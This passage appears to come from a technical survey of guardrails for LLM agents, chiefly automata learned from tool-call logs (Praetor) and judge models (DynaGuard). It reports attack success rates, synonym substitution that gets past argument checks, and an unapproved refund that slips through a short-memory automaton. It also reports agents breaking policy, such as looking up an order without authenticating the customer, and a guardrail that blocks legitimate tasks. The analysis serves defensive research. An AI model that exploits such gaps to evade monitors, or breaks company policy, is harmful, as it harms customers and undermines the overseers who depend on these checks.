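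A learner given both good and bad runs can eventually find a correct automaton with a simple method. It goes through all automata in order of size and picks the first one that fits the examples so far. Some example eventually rules out each wrong automaton that comes before a correct one. However, the learner can't detect when this has happened, so the theorem doesn't establish how many examples a company needs.

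### Learning from an agent's records

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a system that learns an automaton from records of an agent's tool calls, using good runs only. Praetor then blocks any call that the automaton doesn't allow.

Each state consists of a tool and the three tools called before it. The automaton allows any step between states that appears in the records. Every step also limits the tool's arguments. A number must lie within the recorded range, widened slightly, and a text must be close in meaning to the recorded texts, as measured by a small language model. The program removes states with fewer than three recorded steps leading out. For a customer-service agent with 15 tools, 500 records gave an automaton with 450 states.

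Learning only automata that track the last four calls avoids the limit set by Gold's theorem. With 15 tools, there are finitely many combinations of four calls, so enough good runs will eventually include every permitted one.

However, Praetor can't learn rules that require a longer memory. Suppose a refund requires an earlier approval, and the records often contain "approve read read read read refund" and "read read read read logout". After four reads, the automaton's state no longer includes the approval, so both runs are in the same state. The automaton therefore also accepts the tool sequence "read read read read refund", a refund without approval. Only the limits on arguments could stop this refund.

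In Dang's tests on three structured workflows, attacks succeeded 79.0 percent of the time without protection, 12.8 percent with Aegis, which does not track the order of calls, and 2.2 percent with Praetor. Praetor did worse when tasks were more varied, with 12.6 percent of attacks succeeding against a research agent with 64 tools. Attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past the text check 18 percent of the time, so sensitive arguments such as file paths need exact lists of permitted values.

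Praetor also makes some legitimate tasks fail by blocking a call they need:

| Setting | Legitimate tasks that fail |
|---|---|
| Automaton from the original records | 2.0% |
| Automaton from 5,000 records | 0.2% |
| A fifth of the agent's tools replaced | 24.0% |
| The same, after people approved 350 new sequences | 3.8% |

The first figure comes from 2 failures among 100 records that Praetor hadn't seen, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent. The blocked calls were unusual sequences or had slightly unusual arguments. The rate rises to 3.2 percent if the memory is one call longer and to 7.1 percent if it is two calls longer, because each combination then appears less often in the records. A reviewer decides what the specification should be by approving the 350 sequences, which Dang estimates would take 90 seconds each, or 8.75 hours in total.

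### When the specification repeats the error

Praetor's records count as benign if no attacker interfered with the agent, even if the agent broke the company's policy. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, GPT-5 without restrictions broke the airline policy on more than a quarter of ordinary tasks. An automaton built from such records would allow any violation that occurred often enough.

Learning a specification from the same system it will be used to check is circular, because the system will mostly pass even where it is wrong. Specifications taken from a network's own activation patterns have the same weakness. Translation can also be circular, though less obviously. If one model translates the rules and a similar model runs the agent, both may read "before proceeding with any task" as "once ever" when the company meant "once per session", and the verifier will find no violation.

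The objection is weaker when the aim is to detect change. If an attacker makes an agent behave differently from how it did last month, Praetor can detect the change even if last month's behaviour wasn't perfect. For verification, which checks whether the behaviour was right in the first place, there are three main replies to the objection.

One way to catch a language model's mistakes is to compare its output with independent data, such as records of experienced staff handling the same requests. Those records can contain mistakes too, but probably not the same ones. Another way is to compare how models from different developers translate a policy. If the translations disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the models may have learned from much the same text.

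Another approach is to have a person judge a short run on which the candidate translations disagree, such as "confirm logout read". Dantas and colleagues list a similar comparison as future work. This approach works well when at least one candidate is right. If all of them contain the same error, they agree on the runs that would reveal it, so the program has no such run to show the person.

The third is to run the checks for vacuity and consistency. They would catch the one-state automaton that accepts everything, but they would miss "once ever" because it is a sensible rule, though the wrong one.

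### Leaving the specification in English

A model can also judge compliance with the English text directly, without a translation. DynaGuard, which Kamath and colleagues included in their comparison, does this for agents. A judge model with 8 billion parameters receives the policy document and decides whether each proposed call obeys it. Across three open-weight models, average compliance rose from 38 percent without a guardrail to 74 percent with DynaGuard.

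In one case, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent looked up the order without authenticating the customer, and DynaGuard allowed the lookup. DynaGuard also blocked useful work. With the largest of the three models, the share of ordinary retail tasks completed within the rules fell from 25.5 to 9.6 percent. A larger judge might do better.

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, apply the idea to memory errors in C and C++ programs, such as using memory that the program has already released. A language model describes what each function requires and what it does, mostly in English. It starts with functions that call no others and uses their descriptions when it checks the functions that call them. One motive is that models struggle with formal specifications for larger programs. On a benchmark they cite, models wrote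 well-formed specifications for programs with several functions 95.67 percent of the time, but only 3.69 percent passed verification.

Describing functions separately improved results on several, but not all, groups of test programs, especially for smaller models. The circularity objection is weaker here than for a company policy because, although the model infers the descriptions from the code under test, people had already decided what counts as a memory error.

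English can express requirements that no automaton can, such as "stay neutral", and a language model can judge runs against them without translation. But the model's judgment carries no guarantee. An inclusion check covers every run of an automaton, and its result follows from the definitions. A model's "yes" is a prediction about one case, and it may change if somebody rewords the policy or the run. A program also can't search an English sentence for contradictions or compute the shortest run that violates it. Tests on labelled runs can estimate how often the model misjudges similar runs, but an attacker will look for different ones.
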